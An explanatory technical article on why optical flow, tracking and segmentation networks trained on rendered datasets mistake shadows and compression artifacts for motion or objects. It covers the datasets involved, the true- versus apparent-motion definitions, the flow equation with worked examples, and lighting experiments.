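# Why vision models trained only on rendered data mistake shadows and compression artifacts for objects and motion

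## Models that learn from rendered scenes, and what real video adds

Most computer vision systems that estimate motion, depth or the outlines of moving objects are neural networks trained on images paired with the correct answers. These examples usually come from computer graphics. A program such as Blender, an open-source 3D suite, renders a scene and outputs the answer along with the image. Networks trained this way lose some accuracy on real camera footage, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Part of this loss occurs because the networks detect motion where nothing moved, or an object where there is only a shadow, a blank wall or a compression artifact (a pattern that lossy compression adds to the image).

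The models in this section perform four tasks. Optical flow gives the displacement of every pixel from one frame to the next. If a van moves twelve pixels to the left, each pixel on the van should get the vector (−12, 0), and each pixel on the parked car behind it (0, 0). Point tracking follows a chosen surface point through a whole video and indicates when it is hidden. For example, it should follow the badge on a cyclist's jacket and mark it as hidden while it is behind a lamp post. Depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance from the camera. Stereo depth estimation compares two side-by-side views and measures disparity, the horizontal shift of a point between them, which is large for a nearby fence post and almost zero for a hill on the horizon. Moving-object segmentation outlines the objects that move. If a dog runs across a lawn, it should mark the dog and leave out the grass, even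 while the camera pans.

### Why the labels come from a renderer

Researchers can pay people to label objects in photographs from the web, but they can't get training data for optical flow this way. *A Naturalistic Open Source Movie for Optical Flow Evaluation* (Butler, Wulff and colleagues) points out that no sensor measures scene motion directly, and that labelling it by hand is impractical and inaccurate. Each of its 1,024 by 436 frames has about 446,000 pixels, and each pixel needs two numbers, one for horizontal motion and one for vertical. In *TAP-Vid* (Doersch, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), following just 30 points through a ten-second clip took roughly 3.3 hours of annotators' time.

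A renderer already holds the information needed to label its images. Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2015), in *A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks*, modified Blender so that for every pixel it also wrote out the 3D position of the visible surface point in the current frame, the next frame and the previous one. Subtracting two of these positions gives the point's motion in space, and projecting that motion through the virtual camera, whose focal length and image centre are known, gives the optical flow. According to MPI Sintel's *Depth Training Data*, the depth values come from the renderer's Z-buffer, a per-pixel record of distance. Disparity is the focal length times the spacing of the two cameras, divided by depth. In MPI Sintel's *Stereo Training Data*, the second camera is 10 cm to the right of the first. MPI Sintel's *Segmentation Training Data* gets outlines by combining a unique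 number for each mesh with one for each material.

These labels depend on geometry alone. When a shadow slides across a rendered floor in front of a fixed camera, the floor's flow label stays at zero, so training data that include moving shadows can in principle teach a model not to mistake them for moving surfaces. The labels give each pixel only one flow value, which is not enough where a pixel shows two surfaces. Butler and colleagues therefore left out transparency and replaced their heroine's wispy hair with opaque strands. Mayer and colleagues rendered car windows as fully transparent, as if the glass were missing.

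### Four training sets

FlyingChairs is the oldest large training set for optical flow and the least realistic. To make it, Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015), in *FlowNet*, cut 964 Flickr photographs of cities, landscapes and mountains into quarters and pasted rendered chairs on top (809 types, 62 views of each). They then applied random shifts, rotations and scalings to the chairs and the background to make the second frame, which gave 22,872 image pairs. The chairs are cut-outs, so they cast no shadows on the background. The photographs contain shadows of their own, but these move with the surfaces they fall on. Sensor noise and any traces of JPEG compression in the photographs do the same, because both frames come from one photograph. During training, Fischer and colleagues added Gaussian noise and changed brightness, contrast, gamma and colour, but they did not simulate a video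 codec.

FlyingThings3D extends the idea to three dimensions. Mayer and colleagues placed boxes and cylinders on a textured ground plane, then sent 5 to 20 everyday objects along random smooth paths through the air while the camera also moved. The objects come from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. The "clean" version of each image has scene lighting, which the same group later described as realistic. The "final" version adds defocus, motion blur, sunlight glare and gamma changes, but the group does not list sensor noise among the effects. Together with two smaller rendered sets released alongside it, FlyingThings3D came to 2.5 terabytes, so the group saved space by storing the colour images of all three as high-quality WebP, a lossy format. WebP compresses each image separately, so it does not reproduce the frame-to-frame behaviour of video compression.

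Sintel comes from an open-source animated film of the same name. Butler and colleagues rendered 35 clips from it in three passes. The albedo pass has flat colours and no illumination. The clean pass adds shading, shadows that objects cast on themselves, darkening near contact points and mirror-like reflections. The final pass adds fog, defocus, motion blur and colour correction. Because the three passes share the same motion, any difference in a method's error between them comes from appearance alone. The lighting is not always physically realistic; for example, the heroine's head has its own lamps. The frames are stored as lossless PNG images, and the passes do not simulate sensor noise. Sintel has only 1,064 training frames and is used mostly for testing.

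Kubric, the newest of the four, generates scenes rather than providing a fixed set. Greff, Belletti and colleagues (2022), in *Kubric*, connected a physics simulator to Blender's ray tracer, which follows light paths and so produces soft shadows, reflections and indirect light. In the version most used for point tracking, about 20 objects fall and collide while the camera moves, in clips of 24 frames at 256 by 256 pixels. Kubric has the most faithful cast shadows of the four sets. Its pipeline fills the scene, simulates the physics, renders the frames and exports them, with no separate step for adding noise or lossy compression.

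### Degrees of "synthetic"

All three of the larger training sets include some real images. FlyingChairs uses Flickr photographs as backgrounds, FlyingThings3D uses photographs among its surface textures, and Kubric can use 3D scans of household objects, as well as panoramic photographs for backgrounds and lighting. This real content affects the results. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018) trained one flow network three times on artificial motion, changing only the textures. Its average error on Sintel was 5.85 pixels with a computer-generated pattern of flat-coloured cells, 5.08 with cloud-like noise, and 4.57 with photographs.

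Here, "synthetic-only training" means that every labelled example was rendered or composited by computer. Under this definition, the network can start with random weights or with an encoder (the part that turns pixels into features) already trained on real photographs. A network fine-tuned on real video does not count, even if its only labels for that video are pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions reused as training targets.

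### From the lens to the file

A renderer only computes the colour of each pixel, but producing a real video file takes more steps, each of which changes the pixels.

1. The lens blurs whatever is out of focus, and anything that moves during the exposure smears. Wide-angle lenses also leave blur that grows towards the edges once software has straightened the picture, which Mayer and colleagues saw in images from a commercial stereo camera.
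2. The sensor adds noise, which differs from frame to frame and is worst in dim light. Many sensors also read their rows one after another, so fast motion comes out skewed. Butler and colleagues named this rolling-shutter effect as a possible later addition to Sintel.
3. Software interpolates colour. A typical sensor measures only the intensity of light, so a mosaic of filters, usually the Bayer pattern, gives each pixel one colour, and the other two are guesses from its neighbours. The guesses go wrong along sharp edges and leave coloured fringes.
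4. The camera processes the picture: white balance, contrast, sharpening, noise reduction, often stabilisation. Automatic exposure can brighten or darken a whole frame relative to the one before.
5. Lossy coding discards detail and predicts frames from one another to save space, leaving block edges, ringing and flicker. Uploading to a video site usually means another round of it.

The training sets cover only parts of this chain, and they cover the last step least. The final passes of Sintel and FlyingThings3D imitate much of the first step and a little of the fourth. The Gaussian noise that Fischer and colleagues added is a crude substitute for the second, because the noise in a finished file no longer looks Gaussian. Interpolation has spread it over neighbouring pixels, and coding has removed it from some blocks and kept it in others.

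### Real test sets and how they keep score

The standard measure for flow is the end-point error (EPE), the distance in pixels between the predicted and the reference displacement, averaged over pixels:

EPE = (1/N) Σ √((u − u*)² + (v − v*)²)

Here (u, v) is the prediction at a pixel, (u*, v*) the reference, and N the number of pixels. A network that predicts (3, 4) on a motionless wall is wrong by 5 pixels. Averaging can hide such a mistake. A false patch that covers 1 per cent of the frame, with an error of 20 pixels, adds only 0.2 pixels to the EPE. An outlier rate is the percentage of pixels whose error passes a threshold. Under the usual KITTI 2015 convention, a pixel is an outlier if its error is at least 3 pixels and at least 5 per cent of the true displacement. The same false patch adds at most one percentage point to the outlier rate.

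KITTI is the main real-world test for optical flow and stereo. It was recorded from a car fitted with cameras and a laser scanner, and its reference flow is computed from the scanned 3D points and the car's own movement. This calculation assumes that nothing else in the scene moves. The 2015 edition adds moving cars by fitting 3D car models to the scans, but the reference for those cars is only approximate. The scanner does not reach the sky or distant objects, and the reference in the earlier edition covers about half of each frame. A network could therefore predict false motion in a blank sky without lowering its score. The reference also has gaps along object edges, because the scanner and the camera view the scene from slightly different positions. In a 2018 study by Mayer and colleagues, the outputs of two stereo networks differed mostly at object boundaries, and the enlarged examples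 lay in a region with no reference.

Point tracking is usually tested on real video with two parts of TAP-Vid: 30 clips from DAVIS, a video segmentation benchmark, and 1,189 ten-second YouTube clips from Kinetics, a dataset of human action videos. Annotators picked objects, placed points on them and corrected the tracks, while an optical flow network, RAFT, filled in positions between their clicks. Other annotators then checked and revised the tracks until the last one agreed with every label. RAFT's errors could in principle carry over into the reference tracks, but the annotators clicked about ten times per unbroken stretch of track, and tests of their labels gave good results. On rendered clips with known answers, 96 per cent of their points fell within 4 pixels of the true position. On DAVIS, two people following the same point differed by 1.46 pixels on average at a resolution of 256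 by 256.

The choice of points is a bigger limitation here. Doersch and colleagues asked annotators for salient objects, preferably moving ones, and people can only follow points that have some texture. So bare walls and empty floors, where false motion would be easiest to see, have few or no points.

For trackers, position accuracy is the share of visible points placed within a given distance of the reference, averaged over thresholds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. Average Jaccard, scored out of 100, also penalises a tracker for reporting a hidden point as visible or a visible one as hidden.

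### How large the gap is

Doersch and colleagues' tracker TAP-Net, trained for tracking on Kubric alone, scored an Average Jaccard of 65.4 on held-out Kubric clips, 46.6 on Kinetics and 38.4 on DAVIS. Some of this drop is unrelated to rendering. Kinetics clips last 250 frames, compared with 24 for Kubric, so a tracker has far more time to drift. The human annotations also contain errors that the rendered ground truth does not.

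Point trackers score much higher on real video than they did in 2022. *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (Aydemir, Güney and Xie, 2026) reports scores of 67.0 on DAVIS and 55.3 on Kinetics for Track-On2, a tracker whose tracking labels all came from Kubric. The paper describes its training as purely synthetic, but its encoder could still have been pretrained on photographs. Fine-tuning Track-On2 on real videos with pseudo-labels raised the scores to 68.1 and 57.8. The gain was larger on EgoPoints, a set of long videos from head-mounted cameras, where position accuracy rose from 61.7 to 67.3. These gains are only a rough estimate of how much the lack of real video had lowered the scores. They may be too low because the pseudo-labels come from other trackers, which make their own errors, or too high because the fine-tuned model learned from six trackers at once.

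For optical flow, Greff and colleagues trained RAFT on Kubric and measured an endpoint error of 1.89 pixels on Sintel's clean pass and 3.02 on its final pass. Both passes show the same scenes and motions, so the extra 1.13 pixels come entirely from rendered blur, fog and colour changes. On the real driving video in KITTI 2015, the error was 4.82 pixels. This isn't directly comparable with the Sintel errors, because a driving car produces quite different motion, but the same network trained on FlyingChairs had an error of 7.63 pixels on KITTI. Changing the rendered training set therefore removed more than a third of the error on real video.

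## When a predicted motion or object counts as false

RAFT's average error of 4.82 pixels on KITTI combines several kinds of mistake. The network may have got a car's speed slightly wrong, missed a cyclist, or predicted motion on a stretch of road where only a shadow moved. Telling these apart requires a rule for the correct answer when a shadow moves over still ground. Researchers use two such rules, which give different answers for shadows.

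### True and apparent motion

True motion is the movement of visible physical surfaces, projected into the image. Apparent motion is the movement of brightness patterns in the image, whatever causes it. The two are practically the same for a van with lettering on its side driving through even daylight. When a cloud's shadow crosses an empty car park, the true motion is zero everywhere, but the apparent motion follows the shadow's edge.

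The term "optical flow" has been used for both apparent and true motion. *Determining Optical Flow* (Horn and Schunck, 1981), which set out one of the classical methods, defines it as the apparent velocities of brightness patterns. *A Database and Evaluation Methodology for Optical Flow* (Baker, Scharstein and colleagues, 2009) first distinguishes this from true motion, which it calls the "motion field", but then uses "optical flow" for both. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), a test of how flow, stereo and 3D-motion networks cope with damaged images, defines optical flow as the true 3D motion of visible surfaces projected into the image, and cites Horn and Schunck for this definition. The two definitions agree in the setting Horn and Schunck considered, where the brightness pattern moves exactly as the surface does, but that setting requires a flat surface with nothing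 in front of it and uniform light, which a moving shadow disrupts.

Most benchmarks score predictions against the true motion of surfaces. To measure this in real scenes, Baker and colleagues painted hidden fluorescent texture onto objects, moved the scene in small steps, and photographed each step in both visible and ultraviolet light. The visible-light photographs became the test images, and the paint visible under ultraviolet gave the positions of the surfaces. Sintel, KITTI and Kubric also take their reference values from geometry, so the shadow of a tree on a KITTI road has the same reference flow as the road. Mayer and colleagues described the task in 2018 as finding "apparent pixel motion", but their labels came from the known movement of each object. A network that follows shadows therefore loses accuracy on all of these tests wherever there are reference values for the shadowed area.

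RobustSpring works differently, despite its definition. Oei and colleagues run a network on a clean pair of frames and on a damaged copy, and compare the two predictions with each other:

R = EPE[f(I), f(I_c)]

Here f(I) is the flow predicted from the clean frames, f(I_c) is the flow predicted from the damaged frames, and R is the average distance between them in pixels. A low R means that the damage barely changed the prediction. R is computed without the true flow, so it is the same under either definition of flow, and it can't identify false motion by itself. For example, if a network predicts 4 pixels of motion on a still wall both before and after JPEG compression, R is zero on that wall, although both predictions are wrong. If compression removed the false motion, R would rise to 4.

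Oei and colleagues discuss this difference between stability and accuracy in an appendix. A network that always gave the same output would be perfectly stable but useless. A perfectly accurate network could score badly on stability when the added effect changes the motion in view, as falling snow does, because its predictions would change too. Oei and colleagues did not compare predictions with the true flow, partly because someone would have to decide how rain, snow or an elastic warping of the image changes the correct answer. Compression does not raise this problem under the true-motion definition, because saving a file at lower quality does not move any surface in the scene.

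### Hard cases

Horn and Schunck used the example of a plain white ball spinning in place under a fixed lamp to separate apparent motion from true motion. The shading at each pixel depends on the direction the surface faces there, which stays the same as the ball turns. No pixel changes, so the apparent motion is zero even though the surface moves. A network that predicts zero is wrong by the true-motion rule, even though the spin can't be detected from two identical frames. A renderer would still write non-zero motion labels for this ball.

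Betke (2024), in lecture slides on optical flow, presents the spinning ball alongside a stationary ball lit by a moving lamp. The shading moves across the stationary ball, which creates apparent motion even though the true motion is zero.

When a shadow crosses a still floor, the floor's true motion is zero, so any motion predicted there is false. If the person casting the shadow is also in view, the correct answer has non-zero flow on the walking person and zero flow on the shadow, which can look odd because the two meet at the feet. Similarly, if a user clicks on the floor at the shadow's edge, a point tracker's correct track stays on that bit of floor after the shadow has moved on.

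A barber pole's true and apparent motion differ in direction. The pole turns about its vertical axis, so each point on the visible side moves sideways. *On Optical Flow Models for Variational Motion Estimation* (2015) points out that the grey values move upwards, as does the apparent motion. Predicting upward motion is therefore an error under the true-motion rule, although the pole, unlike the floor, is actually moving.

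Reflections and screens are also hard to classify. A lamp's reflection on a car bonnet can move at a different speed from the car. Under a strict reading of the rule, a film playing on a wall-mounted television has zero true motion, since the glass stays still. Few people would say a viewer is wrong to see an actor walk across the screen, but a robot that treated the actor as an obstacle would be making a serious mistake.

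### When "the shadow moves" is the right answer

Baker and colleagues say the choice between the two rules depends on the application. They want true motion for interpreting or reconstructing the 3D world. They prefer apparent motion for frame interpolation, which creates new frames between existing ones, so that highlights on shiny surfaces move realistically. They tested interpolation separately, by withholding the middle frame of a high-speed sequence and measuring how closely an algorithm could recreate it.

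The correct flow for a moving shadow differs between video editing and robot navigation. Suppose an editor slows a clip to half speed, and a shadow's edge moves 6 pixels between two original frames. The inserted frame should show the edge 3 pixels along. If the predicted flow is zero, blending the two originals leaves two faint edges 6 pixels apart. A mobile robot uses image motion to help judge distance and find things that move independently of it, so the same 6 pixels of motion on a bare floor could make it mistake the shadow for a nearby surface or an approaching object.

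Oei and colleagues make a similar point about weather. Rain and snow are disturbances for a self-driving car but may be part of the content for a film editor, so the researchers publish separate results for each type of image damage. Unlike a shadow, a raindrop is a physical object, so reporting its motion on the pixels it covers is correct under the true-motion rule. Oei and colleagues found that current networks tend to spread that motion onto the background behind the drop, which is an error.

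From here on, "false motion" means motion that is false under the true-motion rule, because networks trained on rendered labels learn from true motion and most tests score them on it. A network that correctly ignores a moving shadow under this rule may still be unsuitable for retiming video, where the shadow has to move along with everything else.

### The flow equation

Classical methods recover motion from changes in brightness, and the arithmetic shows how a shadow or a compression artifact can pass for movement. Let I(x, y, t) be the brightness at column x and row y of frame t, in grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose that whatever is at this pixel moves u pixels to the right and v pixels down by the next frame. Brightness constancy is the assumption that it keeps the same brightness on the way:

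I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) = I(x, y, t)

If the movement is small, the left-hand side is close to the old brightness plus the changes picked up by stepping right, stepping down and waiting one frame:

I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) ≈ I(x, y, t) + I_x u + I_y v + I_t

Putting this into the first equation and cancelling I(x, y, t) gives the flow equation:

I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0

I_x is the horizontal gradient, the change in brightness per pixel to the right. I_y is the vertical gradient, the change per pixel downwards. I_t is the change at a fixed pixel from one frame to the next. These three are measured from the images, and u and v are the unknowns. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so we can recover only the part of the motion that runs across an edge from a single pixel. This is called the aperture problem. On a barber pole with stripes at 45 degrees, for example, movements of 4 pixels sideways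 and 4 pixels vertically satisfy the equation equally well.

According to Baker and colleagues, brightness constancy assumes that surfaces look equally bright from every direction, that lighting is uniform, and that the lens doesn't darken the corners of the picture. The equation has no term for a change of light, so it attributes any change in brightness to motion, whether a moving surface, a shadow or a video codec produced it.

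Along a single row of pixels, with vertical motion left out, the equation becomes

u = −I_t / I_x

Three invented cases show what follows. The true motion is zero in all of them.

| Case | Gradient I_x (levels per pixel) | Change I_t (levels per frame) | Resulting motion u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft shadow edge on a still floor | −10 | +30 | 3 pixels to the right |
| Coding noise on a nearly blank wall | 0.5 | 2, up or down | 4 pixels, left or right |
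| The same noise on strong texture | 20 | 2, up or down | 0.1 pixel, left or right |

In the shadow example, five neighbouring floor pixels have brightness 200, 190, 180, 170 and 160. The shadow draws back to the right, and in the next frame the same pixels read 230, 220, 210, 200 and 190. The value 200 has moved from the first pixel to the fourth, as if a printed pattern had slid 3 pixels. Putting u = 3 into the equation gives −10 × 3 + 30 = 0, which is a perfect fit, although no surface moved. The true value, u = 0, leaves 30 grey levels unexplained.

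On the blank wall, the codec has shifted a pixel's brightness by 2 levels, which a viewer would hardly notice. The equation divides this change by a gradient of 0.5 and gives a motion of 4 pixels. With a gradient of 20, the same change would give a tenth of a pixel. This calculation understates how unreliable the estimate is on the wall, because it treats the gradient as known exactly. If coding shifts each of two neighbouring pixels by up to 2 levels, the difference between them can be off by 4 levels, eight times the real gradient.

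Horn and Schunck knew that noise does the most damage where the gradient is weak. When they added about 1 per cent noise to small synthetic images and computed the flow from a single pair, the largest errors occurred there. Their method pulls each estimate towards the average of its neighbours, using a constant, α², that matters mainly where the gradient is small. If the neighbours average zero, one step of the method along a row gives

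u = −I_x I_t / (α² + I_x²)

Setting α² to 4, the square of the 2-level noise, removes most of the false motion caused by noise but almost none of that caused by the shadow. The wall's false motion drops from 4 pixels to 0.24, while the shadow's drops only from 3 to 2.9. Further steps would bring the shadow's back towards 3, because the neighbouring pixels along the edge have the same false motion.

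Other classical methods deal with changes in light more directly. Baker and colleagues describe methods that match the gradient from frame to frame instead of the brightness. This helps when a lamp brightens the whole scene by a similar amount, because the differences between neighbouring pixels change little. The false match remains at a shadow's edge, because the edge has its own gradient, which moves with the shadow. Some methods add unknowns for a change of illumination at each pixel. A movement of 3 pixels and a brightening of 30 levels with no movement can then both fit the floor's brightness values perfectly. Deciding between them requires information beyond those pixels, such as the grain of the floorboards staying still under the shadow, or prior knowledge of how shadows behave.

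A shadow produces a consistent false signal because the pixels along its edge indicate the same speed and direction, often for many frames. Lossy compression produces a false signal patterned on the blocks in which the codec stores the picture. Blank areas amplify any signal, whatever its source. If a lamp flickers and the whole wall darkens by 2 levels, the equation converts this into 4 pixels of motion, just as it would with coding noise.

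### What the equation leaves out

Neural networks estimate flow from patches of pixels instead of solving this equation at each pixel. *INV-Flow2PoseNet* (Fetzer, Reis and Stricker, 2022) describes the steps in PWC-Net, a widely used flow network. PWC-Net passes both frames through layers of filters that turn patches of pixels into features at several resolutions. At the coarsest resolution, it estimates a rough flow from how well the features of the two frames match. It then uses this flow to align the second frame's features more closely with the first's, and repeats the comparison at the next finer resolution. The final estimate for a pixel can therefore depend on a large part of the image around it.

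A filter that covers many pixels can average out a random fluctuation of 2 levels, so PWC-Net would not necessarily output the 4 pixels in the table for that wall. An artifact that repeats across many pixels is harder to average away. A network can also learn from its training data that dark, soft-edged shapes on the ground usually have the same flow as the ground. The equation describes the evidence in the images, but experiments are needed to determine how a network responds to it.

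Fetzer and colleagues argue that strong changes in shading would probably make the standard PWC-Net network fail too, because its only input is the images. Their own version also receives the 3D position and orientation of the surfaces, which don't change with the lighting. To illustrate the danger, they turned an object by about 45 degrees under a fixed spotlight. SIFT, a classical matching method that compares small distinctive patches, failed even though more than 80 per cent of the overlapping surface stayed in view. This shows a weakness of SIFT more than of PWC-Net, and because the object really did turn, it doesn't measure how often a network predicts motion on a still surface.

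### False motion, inaccurate motion and missed motion

Hallucinated motion is predicted displacement where the physical surface did not move relative to the camera. If the surface did move, predicting the wrong speed or direction is ordinary inaccuracy, and predicting little or no displacement is missed motion. Endpoint error (EPE) can't distinguish these three mistakes. Suppose a network predicts 9 pixels of motion for a van that moved 12, 3 pixels for a wall that stayed still, and 0 pixels for a pedestrian who moved 3. Each error is 3 pixels, but only the one on the wall is hallucinated motion.

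Scenes where nothing moves remove this ambiguity. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (2026) includes 250 pairs of frames in which the lighting, shadows or glare change while every object stays still. The correct flow is zero at every pixel, so the length of each predicted vector is the size of the false motion. A researcher still needs a cut-off, since networks rarely output exactly zero. KITTI's outlier rule can provide one. Its 5 per cent condition always holds when the true displacement is zero, so any prediction of 3 pixels or more counts as an error. In the table above, the values for the shadow edge and the blank wall would count as errors, but the value for the strong texture would not.

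The definition is harder to apply when the camera moves. If the camera pans, the floor might shift 8 pixels to the left while a shadow on it moves 3 pixels to the right relative to the floor. A network that follows the shadow then predicts a shift of 5 pixels to the left, but the correct answer is 8. The cause is the same as in the still scene, but the mistake counts as inaccuracy because the floor did move relative to the camera. Another program may still treat the patch as an object moving on its own, because its predicted motion differs from the rest of the floor's by 3 pixels.

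A spurious object is a predicted object, mask or surface with no physical counterpart at the predicted location. For example, if a shop window reflects a car across the street and a depth network places a car behind the glass, the predicted surface is spurious even though the car exists.

In moving-object segmentation, what counts as a mistake also depends on the benchmark's rules. *A Detailed Rubric for Motion Segmentation* (2016) labels every pixel as either static environment or moving object, and the mask should cover all freely moving objects and nothing else. If a person walks with one foot planted, the mask should include that foot, although its correct flow may be zero. The mask should exclude a parked car, even if it moved a minute earlier, and a tree swaying in the wind, because the tree is fixed to the ground. *Deep Learning for Robust Motion Segmentation with Non-Static Cameras*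 (2021) describes similar exclusions in CDnet2014, a collection of indoor and outdoor video. People, animals and vehicles count as relevant motion, but waves, swaying trees, snowfall, fire, and the shadows and reflections of moving objects do not.

A false positive in one of these benchmarks can therefore mark a real object. A mask on the swaying tree breaks the rules even though the tree is real and moving. A mask on the parked car also marks a real object, and only the predicted motion is wrong. A separate mask on a shadow is spurious because no object is there. If one mask covers both a walker and the walker's shadow, the walker is correctly detected and only the part over the shadow is false.

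A missed object is the opposite error, where no mask covers an object that is really moving. Raising the motion threshold for a mask usually replaces false masks with missed objects. In the example of the panning camera, a threshold of 4 pixels relative to the floor would suppress the false patch on the shadow, but it would also drop a distant cyclist who moves 3 pixels per frame.

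## Shadows read as moving surfaces

Where a shadow falls on a floor, the same pixels show both the floor's texture, such as the grain of the boards, and the dark shape of the shadow. The shadow's edge moves with the person or lamp that produces it, so it can move differently from the grain. Because the labels in rendered data give the surface's motion, a network has to learn to report the motion of the grain and ignore that of the edge.

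### What separates a shadow from a dark object

To a first approximation, the brightness I of a matt surface is its reflectance R (the fraction of light it returns) times the light L that falls on it:

I = R × L

A shadow lowers the illumination L but doesn't change the reflectance R. If a shadow halves the light on a floor, a pale board drops from grey level 200 to 100 and a darker one from 160 to 80. The difference between the boards shrinks, but their ratio stays at 5 to 4. A dark rug would instead cover the boards and replace their pattern with its own.

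Two made-up rows of six pixels show how much this helps. In both, a shadow that halves the light moves two pixels to the right across a stationary floor.

| Floor | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Textured | 100, 80, 180, 120, 200, 140 | 100, 80, 90, 60, 200, 140 |
| Blank | 100, 100, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 200, 200 |

On the textured floor, the third and fourth pixels fall to exactly half their brightness and the other four stay the same. A still floor with less light on two pixels explains the whole row. If the row had slid two pixels to the right, the 100 at the first pixel would appear at the third, where frame 2 has 90, and the 80 at the second would appear at the fourth, where frame 2 has 60. The fifth and sixth pixels don't match either, so the texture rules out this motion.

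On the blank floor, a two-pixel shift matches every value that stays in view. A still floor with a moving shadow fits equally well, as does a dark card pushed across the floor, so the row alone can't show which of these happened. The evidence has to come from elsewhere in the picture: how soft the edge is, whether a nearby object has the same outline, or whether the skirting board beyond the shadow stays still.

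In real footage the ratios hold only roughly, because most cameras don't record brightness in proportion to light. Outdoor shadows also often have a bluer tint, because the sky still lights them. A very deep shadow can hide the texture altogether. At 5 per cent of the original light, boards of 200 and 160 levels become 10 and 8, a difference no larger than the 2 levels of coding noise in the earlier wall example. At the shadow's edge, the brighter boards drop by 190 levels. Hard light can therefore turn part of a textured floor into a blank patch with a strong moving outline.

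Developers often change the brightness and colour of training images at random, but this only partly prevents networks from mistaking shadows for moving surfaces. In their 2018 study, Mayer and colleagues measured an error of 6.30 pixels on Sintel when both frames of a training pair received the same colour changes, and 6.12 when the second frame received a further change of its own. A network trained this way learns to match a surface across a change in overall brightness. But changing the brightness of a whole frame doesn't create a moving edge, as a moving shadow does. To learn to disregard that edge, the network needs training images in which shadows cross surfaces, with labels that record only the motion of the surfaces.

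### The 2018 lighting experiment

The same study tested whether such examples help. Mayer and colleagues rebuilt FlyingChairs in 3D and rendered it under three kinds of light, keeping the chairs and their movements the same.

In the shadeless version, the chairs had no lighting effects. Many of the chair models have a single flat colour, so only their outlines showed how they moved. The static version gave each chair a fixed pattern of shading, as if soft light reached it equally from all directions. This shading moved with the chair like paint. The dynamic version used ray tracing and a lamp in a random direction, so the chairs cast realistic shadows, had shiny highlights and changed shading as they turned.

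Mayer and colleagues used a slimmed-down FlowNetC, a 2015 network that compares patches of features from the two frames. They trained a separate copy from scratch on each version, plus one on an equal mixture of static and dynamic images. They tested every copy on all three versions and on Sintel's clean pass. The figures are average end-point errors in pixels.

| Test images | Trained on shadeless | Trained on static | Trained on dynamic | Trained on the mixture |
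|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sintel | 4.41 | 4.16 | 4.22 | 4.24 |
| Shadeless | 2.71 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.83 |
| Static | 2.77 | 2.67 | 2.85 | 2.80 |
| Dynamic | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.74 | 2.86 |

Adding static shading lowered the error on Sintel by 0.25 pixels. Replacing it with the more realistic dynamic light raised the error by 0.06 pixels. On the dynamic test images, where training on dynamic light should matter most, it beat training on static shading by only 0.05 pixels.

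Mayer and colleagues concluded that lighting helps mainly because it puts visible features on surfaces. Shading, for example, gives the network something to match on a flat-coloured seat. Dynamic light adds little to this because highlights cover few pixels. It also makes the task harder, since the network must distinguish shiny materials from matt ones to learn that a highlight sliding over a shiny surface doesn't count as motion. A training set of only chairs may show too few materials for the network to learn this.

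They argue that training on realistic light makes a network dependent on it, which would explain why its error on shadeless images was 2.94 pixels, against 2.71 for the network trained on those images. They suggest that this dependence also explains the slightly worse result on Sintel. Some of the film's scenes have no strong lamp, so objects there have soft shading without the hard shadows of the dynamic training images.

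They summed up the wider study with the phrase "Realism is overrated", meaning that a network can learn basic optical flow from simple images and that sophisticated lighting brings only minor gains. They didn't extend this to every task, and they cite a 2016 study by Movshovitz-Attias and others, which found that more realistic lighting did help networks estimate the direction from which an object is viewed.

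The experiment provides only limited evidence about shadows. It used one old network, one class of object and a rendered film as the outside test. The backgrounds were flat photographs in all three versions, so the chairs' shadows presumably fell only on chairs and never moved across a still floor or wall. If so, even the dynamic images had few examples of the situation in which false motion is most obvious. The scores also average over every pixel, so a large improvement inside the shadows could barely change them.

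Some of the differences may be due to chance, since Mayer and colleagues report no repeated runs. On the dynamic test, the networks trained on dynamic and on static images had errors of 2.74 and 2.79. Half of the mixture's images had dynamic light, so the network trained on it should have had an error between those two, but its error was 2.86. Perhaps the mixture was harder to learn from, or perhaps an error can vary by about a tenth of a pixel from one run to the next. If errors vary that much, the gap of 0.06 on Sintel means very little.

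The order of training could matter too. In another of the study's experiments, a network trained only on FlyingThings3D had a larger error on Sintel than one trained only on FlyingChairs (4.93 pixels against 4.15), although FlyingThings3D has more realistic light. Training on FlyingChairs first and then FlyingThings3D gave the lowest error, 4.05 pixels. Each network in the lighting experiment was trained on only one kind of data. Dynamic light might have helped more in a second stage, after the network had learned to match simple images.

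### Whether flow follows the shadow or the ground

Later work on real video includes a few direct observations of flow at shadows. *RoMo* (Goli, Sabour and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for outlining everything that moves in a video shot with a moving camera. The method computes flow between neighbouring frames with RAFT, estimates the camera's motion, and looks for flow vectors which that motion can't explain. Those vectors mark likely moving objects, and a second network, trained to segment images and video, turns them into full outlines.

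Goli and colleagues, discussing their method's failures, describe flow at shadows as ambiguous. In their example, a cow's shadow moves much like the cow, but RAFT's flow on the shadow matches the ground underneath, so their method leaves the shadow out of its mask. RAFT is right by the true-motion rule. Goli and colleagues still count the omission as a limitation because they want to remove everything that changes before reconstructing a scene in 3D, and a moving shadow also changes the images.

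They cite *The Surprising Effectiveness of Diffusion Models for Optical Flow and Monocular Depth* (Saxena, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) for the claim of ambiguity. The paper introduced a network that refines random noise step by step into a flow map. Different starting noise can give different flow maps for the same two frames, and where the maps disagree, the images probably allow more than one answer. Saxena and colleagues single out reflective, transparent and translucent regions, such as mirrors, car windows and fog.

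The paper mentions shadows when describing its training data. The network was first trained on AutoFlow, a rendered set of moving polygon-like shapes, and then tended to draw such shapes into its flow maps whatever the frames contained. Adding three more rendered sets, FlyingThings3D, Kubric and TartanAir, stopped this and improved fine detail, including at shadows. "Improved" could mean that the flow at a shadow came to match the ground's motion, or that the shadow's outline became sharper in the flow map, which would be an error under the true-motion rule.

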